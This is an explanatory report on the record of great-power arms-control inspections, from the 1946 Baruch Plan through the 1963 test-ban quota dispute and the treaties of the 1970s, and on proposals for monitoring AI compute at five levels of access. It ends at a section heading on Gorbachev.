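# Great powers and intrusive verification: the record on inspections and the prospects for monitoring AI compute

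## What is intrusive verification, and what would compute monitoring reveal?

Arms control verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. It is intrusive when a state has to let foreign inspectors or their instruments onto its territory. The idea is about as old as nuclear weapons. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless relied on satellites and other intelligence for most of the Cold War, and did not begin inspecting each other's missile bases until the late 1980s. New START, the last US–Russian treaty to allow such inspections, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026).

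A small research literature, most of it written since 2023, proposes similar checks on advanced artificial intelligence. It focuses on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is unclear whether the United States, Russia and China would accept such checks, and their conduct since 1946 is the longest record available for judging this.

### The vocabulary of verification

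Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data that bear on an obligation, while verification involves a political-level judgment about whether a party is complying. The same data can therefore support different verdicts. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, examined compliance disputes under three treaties and concluded that resolving them often depended more on politics than on technique. No regime provides certainty. According to Mayhew and colleagues, negotiators aim for an acceptable chance of detecting a significant violation, and each state decides for itself what "acceptable" and "significant" mean.

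National technical means are the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence a state uses to watch another state without entering it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on these alone. A declaration is a party's own account of what it has and where. Under New START, the two sides exchanged data on the type, number and location of their missiles and bombers, then checked some of the entries.

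Most of the checking happens through on-site inspections. Routine inspections are regular visits to declared sites; under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they generally take place no more than three times in ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines such visits with accounting, cameras and seals in its safeguards system for nuclear material. Short-notice inspections also take place at declared sites, but the host learns which site too late to rearrange it. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and during some of them inspectors confirmed the number of warheads on a deployed missile.

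In a challenge inspection, one party demands to see a place because it suspects a violation there. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand one at facilities outside the routine schedule. Portal monitoring keeps inspectors or instruments permanently at a facility's exits to check what leaves. START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty, provided for it at plants that made intercontinental missiles.

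All of these arrangements face what the literature calls the transparency–security trade-off, which also underlies several theories of why states refuse access. For example, current data on missile locations helps both inspectors and anyone planning to attack the missiles. Inspection protocols therefore tend to forbid whatever they do not expressly permit.

Managed access is one way to handle the problem. The parties agree in advance what the host may shroud, remove or put off limits, provided that the inspectors can still check compliance. Mayhew and colleagues count the visits to missile operating bases under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example. An information barrier goes further, because equipment examines a secret object and displays only an agreed answer, such as yes or no, so the inspector never sees the measurement. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed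 such a system between 1996 and 2002 for plutonium from weapons. Information barriers are needed for warheads, which the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) describes as harder to verify than the missiles that carry them. No treaty has yet used such equipment on warheads.

### Why large-scale AI leaves physical traces

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. A data center is a building, or group of buildings, that houses these chips along with their power supply, cooling and networking. In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the numerical values inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. The same chips can then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Training and inference look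 much alike from outside the building.

Chips are bulky and expensive, and few companies can make them, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy and take up almost no space. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Once installed, 10,000 chips with the capacity of Nvidia's H100 draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. Removing that much heat usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square meters.

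Smaller sites leave much fainter traces. A site with 1,000 such chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so each year more of the relevant computing can be done at sites too small for outsiders to detect with today's methods.

### Five levels of access

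Compute monitoring means any arrangement by which an outside party learns where AI chips are, how many there are, or how they are being used. Proposals differ widely in how much access they would give that party. Five levels cover most of the range: remote observation, declared inventories, visits to count chips, usage records, and examination of workloads.

Suppose that a developer runs a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the H100's class. Chips in training spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 percent of that speed, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

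100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Whether such a run is legal would depend on the agreement. Among the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations and another above 10²⁵. Two others prohibit it above 10²⁷ and require a license from 10²⁵. The run in the example would be prohibited under the first two and need a license under the other two.

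**Level 1: remote observation.** *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, all of which a state can pursue without the other side's permission. A 100,000-chip cluster is fairly easy to detect because it draws about 100 megawatts. One image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below, but this is a single study, and no operator in it was trying to hide a data center.

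The observer can identify a building, probably its owner, and its scale to within an order of magnitude. A steady load of 100 megawatts could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine, some of which reach 500 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues would use a site's energy consumption to estimate how many operations it performs, but they expect such coarse figures to reveal only large violations. A determined state could also try to hide a site by building underground or pumping the heat into a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult but do not rule it out. They cite the research organization Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. This level of monitoring reveals little that the host could otherwise have kept from a capable intelligence service.

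**Level 2: declared inventories.** The owner now states the site, the type of chip and the number of chips. From that, anyone can calculate the most computation the cluster could do, which is 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days at full speed. A declaration is not proof, but a false one must match everything visible from outside to go undetected. An owner who declared only 20,000 chips, for example, would have to explain why the site draws 100 megawatts when it should need only 20.

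Experts disagree about how much an inventory of data centers would reveal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider it less sensitive than information about how the compute is used, because a list of data centers contains no models or algorithms. They acknowledge that an enemy could use it as a target list, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is more cautious, and describes the trade-off between transparency and security as most acute where location or capacity figures could reveal other strategic information. Baker and colleagues are probably right about commercial sites that satellites can find anyway, but the size of a cluster inside a weapons laboratory may itself be secret.

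**Level 3: counting visits.** If every chip carried a unique identifier, inspectors could check a random sample of the inventory against the hardware instead of examining every chip. Suppose the owner has secretly moved 1,000 of the 100,000 declared chips elsewhere. An inspector who picks 300 entries at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling would miss chips that the owner never declared. For these, Baker and colleagues borrow an IAEA practice in which inspectors check the building's design for hidden rooms, partly during construction. The owner could still move hardware between visits, unless it was monitored during that time by seals, cameras or portal monitoring at the loading dock.

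A successful count is enough to verify a limit on the number of chips at a site, but it is much less useful for verifying a limit on training. The inspector in the example would know that the cluster could not have reached 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, since that would take 116 days even at full speed. But the same chips would pass 10²⁵ operations in under three days at ordinary utilization, and the inspector could not tell from a count whether they had trained a model, served customers or sat idle.

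Inspectors at a data center would see its chip models, cabling, cooling and guards, and a hostile intelligence service might use the visit to plant a device. Nuclear inspectors have long worked under constant escort for this reason. Managed access could keep data center inspectors away from screens and unrelated equipment.

**Level 4 is usage records**, which show what the chips did over time. They can be activity logs, readings from power meters and network monitors, or cryptographic attestations, which are certificates, signed by the chip, that particular code and data produced a particular model. Reliable records would let the inspector establish that the cluster was busy for 90 days at about 40 percent of capacity, and so calculate the figure of 3 × 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues call this method compute accounting. The developer declares its jobs, and the inspector checks whether they explain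 approximately all the work the chips did.

Measurements from outside the chips are only approximate, and an error of a little over 3 percent on this run is 10²⁵ operations, enough to conceal an entire training run that the stricter drafts would prohibit. Baker and colleagues therefore see such measurements as suited to agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared use.

How much the records disclose depends heavily on the instrument. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that power and bandwidth meters cannot show what is being computed. That reassures the host, but a rival would still learn when a large run began, how long it lasted and perhaps how efficiently the developer uses its hardware. Devices that log the traffic between chips could capture parts of the model or its data, so their output would have to stay behind something like an information barrier. Attestations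 could in principle reveal very little, because a certificate can identify code and data by a cryptographic fingerprint without containing them. But they require both sides to trust the chip, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough for that.

**Level 5: examination of the workloads.** Even a perfect usage record doesn't show whether the agreement allows the model. To find out, an inspector has to test the model for dangerous capabilities, search the training data for prohibited material, or repeat parts of the training to see whether they give the declared result. Repeating all of the training would take a second cluster of the same size, so sampling is more practical. Repeating one of the example run's 2,160 hours would occupy 1,000 similar chips for about four days. From these checks the inspector could learn which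 model the run produced, whether the developer described it truthfully and whether it passes the agreed tests.

The material inspected at this level is the most valuable thing an AI company owns. A rival with a copy of the weights can run the model without having paid to train it, and can learn from the code how to build the next one. Nearly every proposal for this level therefore prevents the inspector from seeing the material. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters, physically secured by both sides, that would take in the developer's files and output little more than a pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried a milder version in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

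A treaty between rivals would require more than a pilot among willing partners. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the confidentiality features in the newest chips would hold against every state-level attacker. The expert estimates it collected on whether purpose-built hardware could do better range from an optimistic two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

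## Why would a state that wants an agreement still refuse inspectors?

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be better off agreeing to limit them, yet they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a state that means to comply could end the fear by letting its rival inspect wherever it wants. They ask why states so seldom allow such inspections when they would gain from them.

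### When access also helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman answer this question with a model of two states, A and B. B could build new weapons, and A wants to prevent this. In each round, A either makes B an offer on the issues they dispute or takes some costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open its territory to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest secretly in weapons. B faces a transparency–security trade-off because opening up makes a secret investment easier for A to detect, but may also show A where B's forces are weak.

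A deal has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B would rather comply. Formally, B complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. One round of secret investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success gives B prospects worth W, compared with V if the deal collapses. The left side is what B stands to lose. S is the value that A and B save by avoiding an arms race or war, some of which A can offer B as a reward for complying. B loses that reward if the investment succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons. If the investment fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, and B loses the reward then too. δ discounts the next round. Better monitoring raises τ, which makes compliance more attractive.

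The security requirement sets an upper limit on access. Monitoring must not reveal so much about B that A would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal, because B cannot hold A to a promise not to exploit what it learns. A deal therefore needs a level of access that is high enough to reassure A and low enough to be safe for B, and sometimes no such level exists.

If monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however much B might gain by cheating, because B could safely grant enough access to make detection almost certain.

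Iraq is one of three settings in which Coe and Vaynman test the model. By 1996 it had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to see that office because it was responsible for concealing the weapons programs. But it also guarded Saddam Hussein at a time when the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. An impartial inspectorate that reported only on compliance could in principle have solved the problem, but Iraq had good reason to doubt that any inspectorate was impartial.

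Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, since aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military production. Britain opposed inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", a shortage that was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it.

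During the Cold War, US–Soviet talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in the early 1970s, after satellites had improved enough to monitor missiles in fixed silos. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles at issue in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces talks. The United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for these in the early 1980s, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections that both sides could tolerate.

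The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves, and they judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials believed. The Iraqi recordings and the Admiralty memorandum are strong evidence of those beliefs because the speakers and writers were not addressing foreigners.

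### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Almost all military technology has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some of it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why some technologies are easier to limit than others by two properties. Distinguishability is how easy it is to tell military from civilian uses, which depends on a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, which depends partly on its cost. Inspectors have to see more to detect a violation when distinguishability is low, and they learn more about things the agreement does not cover when integration is high, because the technology then sits beside other weapons or valuable commercial processes.

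Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies as high or low on each property. Some changed over time, so there are 29 episodes in all.

| Distinguishable? | Integrated? | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Agreements on both |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, early biotechnology | Inspections or narrow bans in some cases |
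| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| No | Yes | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, with major verification problems |

Space technology moved into the last group, which they call a "dead zone", during the 1970s. When the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, satellites had few uses, and US officials thought they could use their own intelligence to tell peaceful satellites from weapons. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses both depended on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive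 ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about other US systems.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. States accept IAEA inspectors anyway. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to low integration, which means that a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but raised no concern about the rest of the country's defenses.

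The pattern fits the theory, but it rests on only five episodes, which Vaynman and Volpe coded themselves. The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, supports the theory only because its verification is so weak. The breakthrough in the missile talks in the 1970s also has more than one explanation. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasize that the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into silos and kept its space rockets on open launch pads. Both changes probably mattered, since the silos helped American analysts only because satellites could see them.

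Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in code and it will be part of so many other systems. They suggest that governments try to restrict how states use such technology rather than which states have it. Their forecast covers AI systems, not the chips that run them. Their data set excludes components such as microprocessors, so it contains no direct evidence on compute.

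### An illustrative calculation

Made-up numbers can show how these factors combine. Suppose a state gains 6 if it cheats undetected and loses 14 if it is caught. If p is the chance of detection, the state can expect to lose by cheating when 14p exceeds 6(1 − p), which happens when p is above 0.3. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to the state, and that its loss from leaked information is 25 times the share of full access it grants. It will then refuse to grant more than 0.4 of full access, because the loss would exceed the value of the agreement.

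| Situation | Access needed | Cost of leakage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of detection equals the share of access | 0.3 | 7.5 | Deal |
| Integration halves the detection that each unit of access provides | 0.6 | 15 | No deal |
| The same site, but satellites alone provide a 0.2 chance of detection | 0.2 | 5 | Deal |

In the third case, inspectors need to add only 0.1 to what the satellites provide, which requires an access level of 0.2 because access is half as effective at that site. If satellites provided 0.3, the parties would need no inspectors, as in the missile agreements of the 1970s.

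The second case assumes that other work at the site makes violations harder to spot. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this is partly a problem of distinguishability, while integration mainly makes each visit more revealing. Modeling that effect instead would give the same result. If the host's loss from leakage were 50 times the access granted instead of 25 times, access of 0.3 would also mean a loss of 15. The example simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model by treating leakage as a direct loss to the host. In the model, leakage matters because it makes the other side more tempted to attack or build up its forces.

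### Who decides what is adequate?

The threshold of 0.3 depends on how much cheating is worth and what happens to a state that gets caught. According to the Stimson Center, a US research institute, analysts disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable partly because they make different assumptions about these two things and about the parties' motives. If a skeptical legislator thinks undetected cheating is worth 14 instead of 6, the threshold rises to 0.5. Even with satellites, the host in the third case would then have to grant 0.6 access and would lose 15 by doing so, so there would be no deal, even though the site and the instruments had not changed.

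In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) studies this kind of disagreement in nuclear test ban talks. Because no authority stands above states to rule on whether one of them has cheated, she treats the question of how much evidence is enough as a political problem in its own right. In her account, governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want the treaty and believe that workable checks will not be too burdensome. Opponents of the treaty can use the real difficulties of verification to block it.

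One such difficulty was that a state might be able to hide a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), which also applies Gallagher's argument to AI, describes how both sides of the test-ban debate used this uncertainty. Opponents could assume ideal conditions for evasion and treat any remaining risk as disqualifying, while supporters could stress how hard evasion would be and what a state would suffer if caught. Seismology could narrow the range of plausible estimates, but governments still had to make a political judgment about how much risk to accept, as they did in the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year.

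Opponents of an agreement can also keep asking for more verification. The United States and the Soviet Union had observed two limits on nuclear explosions since 1977 without ratifying them, and from 1982 to 1990 they renegotiated how to verify both. According to *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993), the talks produced useful new procedures but also showed how technical arguments can be misused for political ends. Gallagher's history reports that the Reagan administration announced that a comprehensive test ban was not a priority, even if the United States could verify one satisfactorily.

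Gallagher also took part in this debate, directing the Clinton administration's task force on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and working to build support for ratification, according to the University of Maryland. Most of her evidence comes from nuclear testing, where detection had real limits that opponents could cite. Still, her history exposes a weakness in Coe and Vaynman's argument. They say domestic politics is an obstacle only because the trade-off is so severe that neither side can offer enough access to satisfy the other's hawks. This cannot explain why an administration would decline a treaty it could verify.

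### Rival explanations

Refusing inspectors is weak evidence that a state intends to cheat, though bad faith is a simpler explanation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, doubts that hostile states would ever willingly limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. But American officials concluded from Iraq's obstruction that it was hiding weapons, and they were wrong. During the early Cold War, the Soviet Union regarded inspection before disarmament as espionage, while the United States regarded promises to disarm without inspection as empty. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found little reason to doubt that both were sincere.

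The institute makes a stronger point about enforcement, arguing that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Coe and Vaynman, however, assume in their model that a state responds when it detects cheating. If half the detected violations in the example went unpunished, the expected loss from getting caught would fall from 14 to 7, and the threshold would rise to about 0.46. None of the three cases would then produce a deal, even if the host did not intend to cheat.

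Sovereignty alone does not convincingly explain these refusals, because states that object to foreign inspectors on principle should object to them everywhere. Iraq mainly obstructed inspections at a few sensitive sites. Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement allowed extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. Status is harder to rule out. A presidential palace is a symbol of authority as well as a place where a ruler can be killed, and in the interwar period defeated Germany had to accept intrusive supervision. The British documents nevertheless support Coe and Vaynman, because they focus on empty military stores and on how France would view Britain's promise to defend it.

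The evidence for bureaucratic interest is stronger, and some of it comes from Coe and Vaynman. The Soviet military resisted inspections for years, citing security. During the second round of INF talks, the political leadership concluded that the military was mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a case in which the Soviet Union came to see the trade-off as mild. But if the trade-off is whatever officials say it is, an agency can create one by exaggerating its secrets, which makes the theory difficult to disprove. The episode also suggests that a government's position can change without new technology once its leaders stop believing their own experts. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, including changes of leadership, can make arms control possible.

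A state that is ahead may prefer to keep its lead. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, lists advantage alongside disarmament and stability as a reason why governments negotiate, and finds that all three played a part in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that believes in superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost, and so should welcome a deal that preserves its lead without an arms race. This argument holds only if the weaker side would accept permanent inferiority. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that China will not consider nuclear arms control until it catches up with the United States, and Daley argues that a state expecting a lasting lead from advanced AI would have no incentive to accept monitoring. In the example, a leading state might value the agreement at 4 instead of 10, and would then refuse even satellite monitoring,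 because the loss of 5 from leakage would exceed the agreement's value. If it preferred the race to any agreement on offer, the value would be negative, and it would refuse even if monitoring leaked nothing.

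## How did the United States and the Soviet Union come to accept each other's inspectors?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, was the first to propose that international inspectors police the world's nuclear industry. The Soviet Union spent most of the next forty years refusing inspectors or offering them on terms that Washington rejected. Between 1986 and 1991 it signed three agreements that allowed foreign inspectors to observe its army exercises, count its missiles and live beside one of its arms factories.

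### The plans of 1946

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on June 14, 1946. His speech, which the Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and license less dangerous work.

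Civilian nuclear work is hard to tell apart from weapons work, so Baruch proposed taking the dangerous civilian work away from national governments as well. He thought this would make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, an inspector who found anyone else running one would not need to work out what it was for.

Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. No state could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for a violation.

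Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Under the Soviet draft, as he later summarized it in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), states would promise never to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. Each government would then pass laws to punish violators. In July 1946, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated" and said that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. He also defended the veto and national sovereignty, which, the Otago Daily Times (1946) reported, he called a cornerstone of the United Nations.

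His more specific objections were about timing. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he complained that the American plan put off a ban indefinitely while the United States went on making bombs. In 1948 he added that the plan detailed how to inspect sources of raw materials but set no date for inspecting the plants that produced nuclear fuel. He had a point, because the Soviet Union might have had to open its territory to uranium surveys, and so reveal a good deal about its own program, well before the United States gave anything up.

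By then Moscow accepted inspection in principle, though partly for tactical reasons. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files that give the background to this shift. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. The following month Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

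In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. So even if both governments were sincere in their positions on whether inspection or disarmament should come first, as SIPRI thinks, a better timetable would probably not have produced an agreement. The Commission approved its report at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

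### Open Skies

In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed international control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields to warn of preparations for a surprise attack. President Eisenhower made a more ambitious offer at the Geneva summit in July. *Eisenhower Presents His Open Skies Plan* explains that, under his plan, the two countries would exchange maps of all their military installations and then photograph each other's territory from the air.

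Eisenhower discussed the idea with Soviet leaders at a buffet that evening. Charles Bohlen, the US ambassador in Moscow, described their reaction as "100 percent negative" in the *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, said that the flights would only let both intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. He also objected that the plan left armaments as they were and might even allow them to grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the defense minister, that he would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same photographs could reassure each side that the other was not about to attack.

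Both were right about what the photographs could do, so the offer clearly illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Khrushchev wrote more frankly in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was relatively weak, which might have encouraged the United States to attack. He wrote them long after the event, but his account fits the military balance of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had few weapons that could reach America and tried to make them look more numerous.

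In November 1955 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was willing to consider aerial photography at the "concluding stage" of disarmament, according to a US chronology in the archive of ICAAD. Gromyko had also put disarmament before inspection in 1946. The United States began flying U-2 aircraft over the Soviet Union without permission in 1956, and its satellites returned their first pictures of the country in 1960.

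### Three inspections or seven

Aircraft and satellites could not settle the next dispute, which was about nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of seismic stations. They agreed that the network could detect fairly small underground explosions but could not distinguish them from some earthquakes. In those cases, inspectors would have to visit the site and look for radioactive traces.

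The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban that October. Soviet negotiators at first wanted a veto over each inspection. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a fixed annual quota instead, and Khrushchev took up the idea. A quota partly suited both sides, because the inspecting state could make its allotted visits without the host's permission and the host knew in advance how many it might have to accept. It also reduced a complicated technical question to a single number.

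The Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961, and proposed two or three in December 1962. The United States first asked for about twenty. It had come down to between eight and ten by the time of Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), and to seven early in 1963.

The American number depended on how many unidentified events seismologists expected. Suppose some of these events are secret tests and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. Their chance of visiting at least one test is then as follows, using made-up numbers of events and tests.

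| Unidentified events a year, including tests | Secret tests | With 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 8% | 18% |
| 40 | 5 | 34% | 64% |
| 15 | 1 | 20% | 47% |
| 15 | 5 | 74% | 98% |

A state that conducts five tests is more likely to be caught by three random inspections among 15 unidentified events than by seven among 40. Washington could therefore demand fewer inspections as seismology improved, and it did so after American research in 1962 lowered the estimate of how many Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions. Real inspectors would choose events better than chance, but they might also visit the right area and find nothing.

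How high the chance of detection had to be was a political judgment, as Daley describes, and this arithmetic cannot settle it. Kennedy told Khrushchev that inspections were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress", which suggests that Congress was a large part of the reason, since the Senate would have to approve any treaty by a two-thirds vote. Khrushchev made no technical case for three inspections. He replied in January 1963 that "in general, inspection is not necessary" and that he was offering two or three only to reach an agreement.

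The two sides also disagreed about what Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had said. Khrushchev believed Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister that Washington might accept two to four inspections. Dean told Kennedy that the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten. If Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to revive the old offer in the belief that it would produce a treaty, the American demand for more inspections would have looked like a trick. Kennedy had expected Moscow to respond to his reduction with a concession of its own.

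The Soviets worried mainly about espionage, and Kennedy tried to address this. He would accept any reasonable precautions on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and could work freely there. Khrushchev also wanted to limit inspections to areas where earthquakes were common. Kennedy refused, because a tremor in an area that rarely had earthquakes would be especially suspicious. He recognized that such a tremor might occur next to a secret military installation, but thought the two governments could arrange something for this unlikely case.

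Kennedy and Khrushchev came closer to agreement on unmanned seismic stations, sometimes called black boxes. Khrushchev offered three sites. Kennedy complained that all three lay outside the most active earthquake zones and so would do little to identify earthquakes, and he asked for several near Kamchatka and Tashkent. Khrushchev agreed to move two. He was evidently less alarmed by a sealed instrument at a known place than by a visiting team.

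By April 1963 the talks were stuck over what to settle first. In a joint letter, included in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan wrote that Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections first and thought the rest would be easy, while they wanted to settle most of the inspection procedures before fixing the number. Each side had reason to fear that it would make a concession and still not get a treaty.

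The letter suggested a quota covering several years, so that either side could carry out more inspections in a suspicious year and fewer in a quiet one. It gave no figure, but *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a news report in Papers Past, put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years. That averages 4.3 a year, close to the three Khrushchev had offered, though he was already hinting that he might withdraw them.

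In July Khrushchev proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and the three governments signed one on August 5. The Limited Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors because it prohibited nuclear explosions only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side was confident it could detect them with its own instruments. Avoiding inspection had a serious drawback, since the United States and the Soviet Union both continued to test underground for decades.

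### Treaties designed around satellites

The agreements of 1972 also relied on national technical means, such as satellites and other sensors, for verification. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things in ways that would impede verification.

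The negotiators set limits on things that satellites could count, such as missile silos, submarines and large radars. Satellites could not count spare missiles in a warehouse or the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The interim agreement therefore did not limit warheads. During the 1970s both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals grew while their launcher numbers stayed within the agreed limits.

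Nuclear explosions for civil engineering did not fit this approach. The Soviet Union had a large program of them, for purposes such as increasing the flow from gas fields. Such explosions are hard to distinguish from weapons tests, and setting off several together can hide the size of each one. The 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty limited single explosions to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapons tests, but permitted groups of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons. For any group above 150 kilotons, the other side had the right to send observers with instruments to measure the individual yields.

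Leonid Brezhnev's government had thus accepted American observers in principle ten years before Gorbachev's reforms. But no observers went, because the two countries did not ratify the treaty until 1990 and neither ever carried out a group explosion that large under it. The concession also risked little, since the host decided whether to hold such an explosion and could choose a site far from anything secret.

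### Gorbachev and the Stockholm document

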